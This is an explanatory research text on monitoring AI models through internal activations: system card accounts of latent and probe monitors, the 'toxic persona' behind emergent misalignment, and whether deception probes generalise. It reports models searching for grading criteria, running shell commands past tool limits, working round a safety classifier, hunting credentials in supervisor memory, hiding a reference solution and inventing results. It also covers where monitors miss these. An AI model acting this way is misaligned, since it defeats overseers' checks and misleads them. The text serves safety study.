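Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes using two signals to check whether the model represented a situation as a test without saying so in its output. One was a probe built from descriptions of situations with and without phrases such as "this is a test". The other was an activation verbaliser, a language model trained to describe activation vectors in words. The probe was noisy, and the verbaliser can invent details. The two signals were only weakly correlated, but Anthropic had more confidence in transcripts that both flagged clearly.

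The weak correlation could mean that the two methods' errors are fairly independent, or that the methods measure different things. Both read the model's activations, so both might respond to ordinary talk about tests. To reduce this risk, the researchers removed transcripts where the scenario mentioned evaluation or monitoring. They also compared the test scenarios with ordinary use. Signs, mostly unspoken, that the model represented the situation as a test appeared in 7.6% of its turns in the test scenarios. In internal coding work, the verbaliser found them in 7 of about 2,700 turns. Even if all seven were mistakes, the false-alarm rate there would be about 0.3%, though Anthropic cautions that it could be higher in high-stakes work.

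### Monitoring the training of Claude Mythos Preview

The same system card, published in April 2026, describes a monitor built from SAE latents. Anthropic used it during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and searched for problems as follows:

1. The researchers listed concepts in advance, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, awareness of being evaluated, and reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. An automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting examples to find latents for these concepts. The researchers added others that they had noticed in individual transcripts.
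2. They periodically sampled transcripts and recorded the highest activation of the latents on each one.
3. They flagged a transcript if this maximum was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set.
4. A pipeline based on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts into clusters. The researchers removed clusters where a latent was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character invokes it.
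5. They filtered the remaining clusters for concerning behaviour and reviewed the worst ones by hand.

A 99th-percentile threshold flags about 1% of transcripts similar to the calibration set, no matter how many of them are bad. If 20 latents each had such a threshold and were active independently, they would together flag 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% of ordinary transcripts. So misbehaviour has to be separated from harmless activity mostly in the later steps.

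Removing whole clusters deals with the false alarms that a true abstraction produces, but it could also discard a bad transcript that resembles its harmless neighbours, such as one where the model writes a working phishing email as part of a story. Because the concepts came mostly from a list, the monitor could also miss a problem that nobody thought to list.

In one flagged episode, a "strategic manipulation" latent was active while the model searched the filesystem for files related to how its task was scored. It eventually found the grading criteria. In another, the model had to do a task in a web browser but decided its tools were insufficient, so it opened the application finder and used it to run shell commands. Latents for "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" were active while it planned and did this.

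A third alarm pointed to a fault in the training setup. The model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. A latent for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered emptying them. This was a valid solution, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as moral.

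Other transcripts in the card suggest that such latents track more than vocabulary. In one, a safety classifier stopped the model from adding a dangerous permissions flag to a script, so the model wrote a workaround that let the user add the flag later. Latents for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active, though the text it was writing mentioned none of these. In another, a search query was accidentally too broad and revealed an answer the model was not supposed to see. No concerning latent was active when the model wrote the query, but latents for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared.

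These examples count against surface sharing, but they are a small selection. Anthropic doesn't report what share of the monitor's flags were right or how many bad transcripts it missed, so we can't fill in the formula above for this monitor. The labels also need careful reading, because in the permissions case the verbaliser's descriptions suggest that the model treated its workaround as legitimate. The researchers conclude that the latents tracked the circumvention of a check, without showing that the model represented this as wrong.

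### When a strong response leads to refusal

The model's attempt to find missing credentials shows why even an accurate label can be hard to use. A user had asked it to fix a bug and push a signed commit (a code change with proof of who made it). The model reported that it lacked the credentials, and the user replied that it had managed before. The model then searched for access tokens and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the process that supervised it. A latent for "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off throughout and peaked when the model suggested tools for reading that memory.

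If this latent simply promoted risky actions, adding its direction to the activations should have made the search more common. It did the opposite.

| Steering along the latent's direction | Effect on the model |
|---|---|
| Negative | It didn't consider reading the process's memory and pursued the task by ordinary means |
| Moderately or strongly positive | It more often stopped, flagged the task as unsafe and refused to continue |

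In some other settings, moderate positive steering made a bad action more common, and refusals took over only at higher strengths. Anthropic attributes this to the latent carrying both the idea of the risky action and a negative connotation. On this account, weak steering makes the action more prominent, so the model is more likely to take it, while strong steering triggers a guilt or refusal mechanism that overrides this effect.

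This is a candidate for associative sharing. People who write about unsafe code often warn against it, so a latent could come to represent both the code and the disapproval. To support this explanation, the researchers compared the latent's direction with emotion directions they had derived from stories about characters feeling those emotions. The ten closest emotions were all negative and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". But the directions for these emotions are probably similar to each other, so they are not ten independent pieces of evidence. The cosine similarity for the top three was only 0.13, so each accounts for less than 2% of the latent direction's squared length.

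The latent might instead represent only danger, and the model may go ahead when it recognises danger weakly and stop when it recognises it strongly. If the latent combines risky code with disapproval, it should also respond to disapproval of things other than code, and respond more weakly to dangerous code that its writer is proud of. Researchers could also remove the part of the direction that lies along the negative emotions and steer with the rest. If the negative connotation causes the refusals, this should make them rarer and the risky action more common. Strong steering may also have produced unnatural activations, although the refusals appeared well before the output degraded.

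On either explanation, a high reading could come from a model that is about to do something dangerous or from one that is about to refuse. If refusals also produce the highest readings in ordinary use, raising the threshold to reduce false alarms would flag refusals and miss misbehaviour. The monitor has to check what the model did next. Penalising the latent during training would be risky because it might remove part of what makes the model refuse. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the monitor found, but never used the latents' activations directly as a training signal.

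Emotion directions can also mislead a monitor. In tests on destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" reduced the model's deliberation and made these actions more common. Steering towards frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. Without steering, destructive actions also tended to follow higher activity along the positive emotion directions. A monitor that flags distress would therefore be poor at detecting this behaviour, since the model was more likely to act destructively when distress signals were low.

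### Changes in later system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June, describes much broader monitoring. The researchers trained probes for emotions and for concerns such as dishonesty, reward hacking and evaluation awareness, and ran them on every transcript for most of post-training instead of on periodic samples. A probe uses the whole activation vector, so it avoids the gaps that splitting and absorption leave in a single latent, but it depends on the training examples that researchers choose.

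For the most concerning transcripts, an automated investigator also had access to descriptions from an activation verbaliser. Anthropic warns that these descriptions can be made up. Even an accurate description may show only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it reasons about the concept or acts on it.

A probe for "feeling bored" flagged a transcript in which a coding agent had found the finished reference solution in the project's history. The task didn't forbid looking at it, but the agent presented its choice as ordinary engineering and didn't mention the reference in its report. The alarm was useful, even though boredom is not reward hacking. Tedious work and shortcuts may often occur together, which would make this associative sharing. The alarm may also have been luck, since some probes will flag a bad transcript by chance when many run on every transcript.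 One case can't distinguish between these explanations, so it doesn't justify using boredom as a general alarm for reward hacking.

The same card describes a concept that the researchers tried and failed to measure with SAE latents. During training, the model sometimes represented the fact that a grader would score its work, usually without mentioning it. The verbaliser found many such cases in some coding tasks, and probe readings were higher on the transcripts it had identified. The researchers suspect that their SAE dictionaries lacked the relevant latents or that their way of interpreting latents was inadequate, and suggest that the concept may be too complex and compositional. If a monitor has no labelled latent for a concept, that is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

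By September, the analysis of internal activity in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 started instead from transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged. Used this way, internal evidence can help explain suspicious behaviour, but it can't find a bad transcript that looks normal from the outside.

In one of these transcripts, the model had written two strategies for a computer game and reported that one "wins decisively" in its runs. It had no tools for running code, so the text alone showed that the claim was false. According to the verbaliser's descriptions, the model "never actually ran it in the session" and was inventing the experiment. If these descriptions are accurate, the model represented the claim as a fabrication, which rules out an honest mistake.

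### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Everything so far concerns single transcripts, but a latent that becomes more active after further training can also serve as a warning about the whole model. The best-studied case involves emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

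*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reproduced the effect by training models on incorrect advice about eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When one model trained on bad advice about cars was asked for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice about the same subjects had no such effect.

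To find out what the narrow datasets had in common, the researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations, using part of its original training text. They recorded each latent's average activation on 44 test questions before and after the additional training, and selected 1,000 latents with large increases. They then steered the model with each one and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misaligned answers.

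Latent 10, named for its rank in the list of increases, was the most effective. It is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. It also activates on jailbreaks, prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training, especially those that have the model play a character. Wang and colleagues call it a "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

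Their explanation is that the model learned many kinds of character from its original training text. One such character makes insecure code or bad health advice more likely, so strengthening it lowers the loss on any of these datasets, but also strengthens the character's other behaviors. Results from reinforcement learning give some support to this account. That training provides only a score for each answer, with no malicious text to imitate, yet rewarding incorrect answers also led to broad misalignment. Some of these models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

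There is fairly strong evidence that many cases share one feature. Latent 10 was more active in every misaligned model they examined, and its increase perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones. This is partly a result of selection, because they ranked the latents by their average increase over nine of the misaligned models. However, they report that comparing a single misaligned model with the original is enough to find the most relevant latents. Steering also works in both directions, which selection by activation alone can't explain.

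The common property is probably a kind of character, which is narrower than "misalignment". Steering with latent 10 produced more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, while steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. Several of the ten latents concern sarcasm, and their directions are more similar than random ones but clearly distinct. Different datasets activated different combinations of latents and led to different patterns of misbehaviour, none of which matched the effect of any single latent. A monitor that watched only latent 10 could therefore miss a model whose main problem is false information.

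As a warning sign, the latent reacted early. The researchers mixed correct and incorrect examples in varying proportions, always with 6,000 examples in total.

| Training data | Share of incorrect examples at which latent 10 clearly rose | Share at which tests showed misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 5% | 75% |
| Health advice | 5% | 25% |

When 5% of the training data was incorrect, latent 10 was raised but the model still scored 0% on the misalignment tests. Wang and colleagues present this as early detection, since larger shares of the same incorrect data did produce misalignment. But a developer usually has only one dataset, with a fixed share of errors. If that share is 5%, the monitor flags a model that passes the tests, and the developer can't tell from the flag whether the tests missed something. They probably did in another experiment, where a model trained to cheat on coding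 problems had a raised latent 10 and scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but showed more deception and sabotage of oversight on other tests.

False alarms are also less of a problem for this kind of monitor than for one that judges transcripts. This monitor averages over many answers, so an occasional harmless activation matters less, and it produces one result per training run instead of a million. But it needs a version of the model from before the training for comparison.

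Wang and colleagues describe their study as a relatively easy test. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for and had questions that reliably produced it. The additional training was also brief and narrow, so the persona was likely to be among the largest changes. As a partial check, they repeated the ranking using activations on the training data instead of the test questions. Latent 10 and three latents for sarcastic characters were still in the top 100. The researchers don't know whether the next step, finding which latents cause misbehaviour, would work if the misbehaviour weren't known in advance.

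Later evidence from Claude Mythos Preview suggests broad features may explain less about the effects of longer and more varied training. Anthropic took transcripts that ended just before a bad action and compared how the model continued them before and after post-training. Cheating on tasks and excessive eagerness became more common, while deception and destructive actions became modestly less common. If training had strengthened a single persona, all four would more likely have increased.

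The researchers struggled to trace these changes to particular internal representations. In some cases, a simple search of the training data for key phrases or commands worked better, turning up examples that had directly rewarded closely related behaviour. This doesn't contradict the results for GPT-4o, where the training was deliberately narrow. But Anthropic also found that the causal effects of individual latents often changed during post-training. A latent that promoted misbehaviour at one stage might have a different effect at another, so engineers who rely on a persona latent would need to repeat the steering tests as training continues.

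## Whether deception is one feature or several

A deception monitor is most useful if the model represents every kind of deception in the same way. Engineers could then train the monitor on lies that are easy to produce, such as false statements made on request, and expect it to catch an agent that hides what it has done. If the model represents different kinds of deception separately, the monitor may miss any kind absent from its training data. Good evidence supports each possibility.

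### Training on simple lies

The best-known evidence for a general representation comes from a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes their method. They instruct the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then add a simple statement such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal". They write the statement themselves, use the same one after both instructions, and leave out the activations for its last five tokens, so the probe has to learn the effect of the instruction instead of whether the statement is true.

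They then tested the probe where the model had a reason to deceive, for example by concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a test of its abilities. Its AUC (area under the curve) was above 0.96, which means that a randomly chosen deceptive response had a more than 96% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen honest one. For example, if three deceptive responses score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the deceptive response scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means the probe tends to rank honest responses as more deceptive.

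AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a working monitor needs one. In *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found a mistake in how the released code set the probe's threshold. Correcting it reduced the share of deceptive responses caught at a 1% false-positive rate from at least 96% to 73.2%, though the probe still ranks responses well.

*Rift* reports even broader transfer. A probe trained only on English lies had an AUC of 1.000 on lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, and probes also transferred between role-played lies and a bluffing game. However, results across model families were mixed once the researchers controlled for answer length. Transfer between languages is also weak evidence of transfer between kinds of deception, since a model can tell the same kind of lie in five languages.

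### A much larger training set

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) is the strongest recent evidence that one probe can work across many settings. Its training set has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, and half the transcripts contain a knowing falsehood, a statement the model believes to be false. This definition does not require intent to deceive, and it excludes statements that are misleading but true. In a typical transcript, the assistant gives a wrong answer and then replies "Yes" when the user asks whether it answered accurately.

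Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on nine models from the Qwen3.5, Nemotron-3 and Kimi K3 families, acting as agents with access to tools. In some runs, the system prompt gave the agent a hidden task that the user had not asked for. After each step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" They filled in the model's answer as "No" and then as "Yes", and used the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers. The probe should flag every step from the start of the hidden task.

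The table shows the share of these steps caught at a 1% false-positive rate in BashArena, a collection of system-administration tasks. The probe in the table combines activations from six layers and many tokens. The text monitors are language models that read the transcript and give each step a suspicion score from 0 to 100.

| Agent | Probe | Claude Haiku 5.5 reading the text | The agent's own model reading the text |
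|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% | 35% | 42% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 66% | 51% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 48% | 76% |

For Qwen3.5-397B, the probe caught more than twice as many steps as Claude Haiku 5.5, though their AUCs were almost equal, at 0.980 and 0.976. AUC counts every pair of steps, while a strict threshold depends on the few harmless steps with the highest scores. Text monitors are at a disadvantage at strict thresholds because their scores are coarse. Nemotron-3 Ultra gave the maximum score of 100 to 1.03% of harmless steps, so no threshold could keep its false alarms at 1% and still catch anything. GPT-6.1 Sol had the same problem with all three agents. It did better on Kimi K3 in another set of tests, SHADE-Arena, where it caught 65.1% of the steps, compared with 64.5% for the best probe.

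The probes also had more information than the text monitors in this comparison. The text monitors did not receive the system prompt containing the hidden task, while the probes presumably read activations from a model that did. But the probes couldn't succeed just by detecting a hidden task, because steps the agent took before starting it counted as harmless.

These results support a general representation, but it may represent something narrower than deception. Whatever the agent did, the added question elicits the same kind of statement, a false "No", so the probe only has to detect that this answer is false. Exaggeration, evasion and forgery could still have separate representations while the agent is engaged in them. The difference may not matter to an engineer, as long as somebody thinks of a question that covers the misconduct.

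The same approach worked on some lies that nobody could identify from the transcript. Cooney and colleagues had trained models to pursue hidden goals and deny having them. Detectors without access to the models' written reasoning had a median balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on these models. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested seven of these models and one of their own, and their probe had an AUC above 0.90 on five of the eight, though AUC and balanced accuracy aren't directly comparable. A simpler method, comparing the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying that it had lied, had the same median AUC as the probe, 0.91.

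### Probes for sixteen kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues argue that no single probe works for every kind of deception. They trained 2,000 probes, mainly on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the statements, the layer and the tokens used. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and no other choice explained more than 3%. They then wrote a pair of instructions for each of 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, bluffs, evasion and forgery, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

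| Probe | Average AUC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| The original honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 |
| The single best probe, chosen on separate validation data | 0.721 |
| The best of the 16 kinds, chosen afresh for each dataset | 0.797 |

Like PRISM's best of five descriptions, the last figure overstates what an engineer could achieve, because the researchers chose each probe by its score on the test data. With about 200 responses in a dataset, the standard error of an AUC is around 0.04, so the best of 16 equally good probes with independent errors would appear about 0.07 better than it is. The actual bias is probably smaller because many of the probes give similar scores, but it could account for a good part of the 0.108 gain.

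Two further tests suggest that some of the gain is real. The probe that performed best on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. The researchers also generated a new dataset for each kind of deception by prompting the model either to engage in it or not to, with wording unlike that of the training instructions. The matching probe ranked in the top three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about 3 cases expected by chance, and it beat the original probe in 12 of 16.

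The synthetic test uses no hindsight, but its training and test data both come from instructions to deceive in a particular way, so a probe could do well by recognising similar instructions. Natarajan and colleagues also note that many probes did well on the datasets for evasion, hoaxes and forgery, which suggests a shared signal.

The number of separate kinds of deception seems to be well below 16. When the researchers grouped the probes by how similarly they scored responses, the deception probes fell into four clusters, which don't follow an obvious scheme. The "forgery" instruction is to fabricate details or evidence, and the "counterfeit" instruction is to make up sources or evidence. These sound nearly the same, yet the forgery probe is grouped with the evasion and white-lie probes, while the counterfeit probe is in a cluster by itself. If the network does divide deception into kinds,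 they may not match those in a human classification.

The result of 0.721 comes from the best probe trained with one pair of instructions and about 200 simple facts. The study didn't train a probe on all 16 kinds together, so this result also doesn't set a limit on what one broad probe can do. For nine of the ten datasets, probes trained on part of the dataset had an AUC of at least 0.993 on the rest. The activations therefore contained the information, but it is still unclear whether one direction can capture it across all the datasets.

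### Lies with and without an instruction

Most training data for deception probes come from models that were told to lie, but a monitor has to catch spontaneous lies, which nobody asked for. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed and spontaneous lies in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using scenarios that gave the model an incentive to deceive to produce the spontaneous ones. Luikham separated fabrication (stating something false) from omission (leaving out something relevant).

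The table shows how well probes and steering directions from one setting worked in the other. The steering scores are another language model's ratings of deceptiveness, from 0 to 100, before and after steering towards deception.

| Test | Instructed, applied to spontaneous | Spontaneous, applied to instructed |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy of the transferred probe | 0.893 | 0.980 |
| Balanced accuracy of a probe trained in the target setting | 0.934 | 1.000 |
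| Steering towards fabrication | 6.2 to 84.8 | 0.0 to 22.4 |
| Steering towards omission | 49.7 to 75.5 | 1.1 to 80.9 |

Probes transferred better from spontaneous to instructed lies than the reverse, but the difference was small when they only had to tell honest responses from deceptive ones. Each transferred probe kept at least 95% of the accuracy possible in the target setting. The difference was much larger when the probe also had to name the kind of deception. A probe trained on instructed lies correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, where guessing among three classes would give 33%. A probe trained on spontaneous lies correctly classified 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them also detects the obvious ones. The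 noisier labels for spontaneous lies may instead have kept the probe from relying on details specific to its training setting.

Steering transferred better the opposite way, at least for fabrication. For omission, the spontaneous direction steered spontaneous prompts at least as well as the instructed direction did, so instructed directions do not always steer better.

Detection and steering also worked best with activations from different places. Probes did best on the tokens of the response, where the spontaneous and instructed directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. This suggests a common component, with plenty left over. The most effective steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where the similarities were only 0.05 and 0.01. A probe trained and tested there on spontaneous lies was barely better than guessing, at 0.530. So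 the successful steering is not good evidence for a shared direction. As with the five "agency" vectors discussed earlier, nearly unrelated directions can push behaviour the same way. (Luikham measured these similarities at layer 35 and steered at layers 19 to 32, where they may differ.)

### When a lie and an honest answer use the same words

The hardest test for instruction-trained probes is a dataset in Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that open models produced. In this dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although earlier tests showed that it knew. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's own probe for Llama-3.3-70B has an AUC of 0.12 on this dataset. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found similar AUCs of 0.14 and 0.13 at two depths in a Mistral model.

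The probe evidently detects some relevant signal but scores it in the wrong direction, and wording is a likely cause. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge. A rule that flags every denial as a lie would have an AUC of 0.916, and one that treats every denial as honest would have an AUC of 0.084, close to the probe's.

To control for wording, Al Zami and colleagues compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. They tried several directions based on the difference between deceptive and honest characters the model had played. At the model's middle layer, none separated the lies from the honest replies better than random directions did. A direction based on the difference between questions the model can answer and questions nobody can answer did separate them, clearly on two of the four models and narrowly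 on a third.

This suggests a reason why deception might look like several features even if the network uses the same few variables throughout. A lie about knowledge is a mismatch between what the model knows and what it says:

| | Reply claims knowledge | Reply denies knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer | Honest | Lie |
| Model doesn't know | Lie | Honest |

This is the same pattern as in the monkeys' button task, where no linear readout of two separate variables could choose the right action. No linear probe can detect both kinds of lie unless the network also represents the mismatch itself. A probe trained only on denials can succeed by reading knowledge, but it will classify bluffs as honest. The added question in the FIBS study avoids this problem by fixing the answer at "No", so a linear probe only has to read whether the agent did what the question asks about.

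A nonlinear probe could detect the mismatch, but only if its training data include both kinds of lie. Moustafa and colleagues tried a quadratic probe, which averaged an AUC of 0.42 over four datasets, slightly below the linear probe's 0.47. Their probes on SAE latents did about as well as probes on the original activations, so using the latents didn't solve the problem.

### What could reconcile the results

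*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that models have both general and specific directions for truth. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of statement (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. Nearly all of them failed (AUCs of around 0.55) on sycophantic lying, in which the model changes its answer to match the user's opinion. But a single probe trained on every kind together did well on all of them. After the researchers removed the directions shared between kinds, they still found directions that worked for one kind and were near chance on the rest.

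A common core with parts specific to each kind of deception would explain most of the results so far, including Luikham's cosine similarity of about 0.5. A probe trained on one kind of lie may rely mostly on the part specific to that kind, as in the earlier example of a shared axis for "closed" alongside one used only for bridges.

However, a probe that works on everything in its training data could be a sum of separate directions, like the unit that added separate signals for closed bridges and closed tunnels, so it doesn't prove that there is a core. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility because of their steering results on a smaller Llama model, where most specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers and the general one slightly reduced it. But the test used only factual questions, which favours directions fitted to facts.

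Leaving one kind of lie out of the training data is a better test, because a sum of separate directions should fail on a kind it doesn't include. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on all but one of their datasets and tested it on the one left out. Excluding the dataset of denied knowledge, the average AUC on Llama was about 0.92. This supports a core that covers many kinds of lie, with at least one important exception.

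The benefit of varied training data is less clear. In the FIBS study, probes kept improving with more transcripts. But with 39,000 transcripts, drawing them from 28 families instead of 14 changed the average AUC by at most 0.005. Perhaps a few families are enough to find a general representation. The families may also be less varied than they look, since 19 of the 28 add a follow-up question to existing material.

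Another possible explanation is that some probes track role-play or fiction. Training instructions that begin with "pretend" make this more likely, and Natarajan and colleagues found that their original probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. When the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully admitted that the company had known about software problems, the original probe flagged the answer as deceptive, perhaps because the truth didn't suit the role. The probe for overt lies did not flag it. But role-play can't be the full explanation, because probes trained on harmless controls such as jokes and role-play formed a separate cluster from the deception probes.

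Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, think the problem starts with deciding which examples to label as deceptive. A model told to play a liar may have no intention of misleading anyone, and some prompts seem to change what a model believes, so that its false statement is sincere. They also distinguish a learned reflex from deception planned to influence someone's beliefs, and note that the two may have little in common internally. If so, the dispute is partly about which examples count as deception.

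Ying and colleagues' own data show how much labels matter. They told a model to pretend to be dishonest and counted its true statements as lies, because the user expected false ones. A probe trained on these labels had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements. The probe had apparently learned from the labels to detect true statements, so its failure to transfer doesn't show that the model has a separate kind of deception.

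Even with good labels, a model's beliefs may depend on the context. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional company when the system prompt said the user was an enterprise customer, and to behave normally for free users. The model told both groups that it had no hidden goal. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of those to free users. The researchers suggest that the model's persona for free users may not "believe" that it has the goal. If they are right, the probe was correct in both cases, but an auditor who tested only the free version would have learned nothing about the goal.

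### One broad probe or several matched ones

Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception worries them most and train a probe for it. This makes sense for a company that has a specific concern, such as an agent that conceals failed tests, and enough realistic examples to check the probe. The probe offers less protection against kinds of deception that nobody anticipated.

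The false alarms of several matched probes add up, as they do for sibling latents. Suppose engineers can accept alarms on 5% of harmless steps. In the FIBS study, a linear probe on Nemotron-3 Ultra caught 78.9% of the hidden-task steps in SHADE-Arena at that rate, but only 45.6% at 1%. If the engineers replace it with five probes whose false alarms don't overlap, each can flag only 1% of harmless steps. Each matched probe would then have to detect its own kind of deception well enough to make up the 33-percentage-point difference. The difference is smaller if the probes tend to flag the same harmless steps.

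A broad probe trained on many kinds of lie is therefore the better default, with a matched probe added where tests show the broad one fails. Sycophantic lies and denials of knowledge are obvious candidates for matched probes, though the earlier steering experiments on sycophancy suggest that even these categories may need dividing. Post-training can also shift the boundaries between categories. In Llama-70B, the AUC of probes for other kinds of truth on sycophantic lies fell from 0.74 before post-training to 0.62 afterwards.

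The test data should include kinds of deception missing from the training data, honest answers in the same words as the lies, and fiction. Detectors still perform only modestly on such tests. When Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each Liars' Bench dataset, each of their six detectors caught fewer than half of the lies on all four models.
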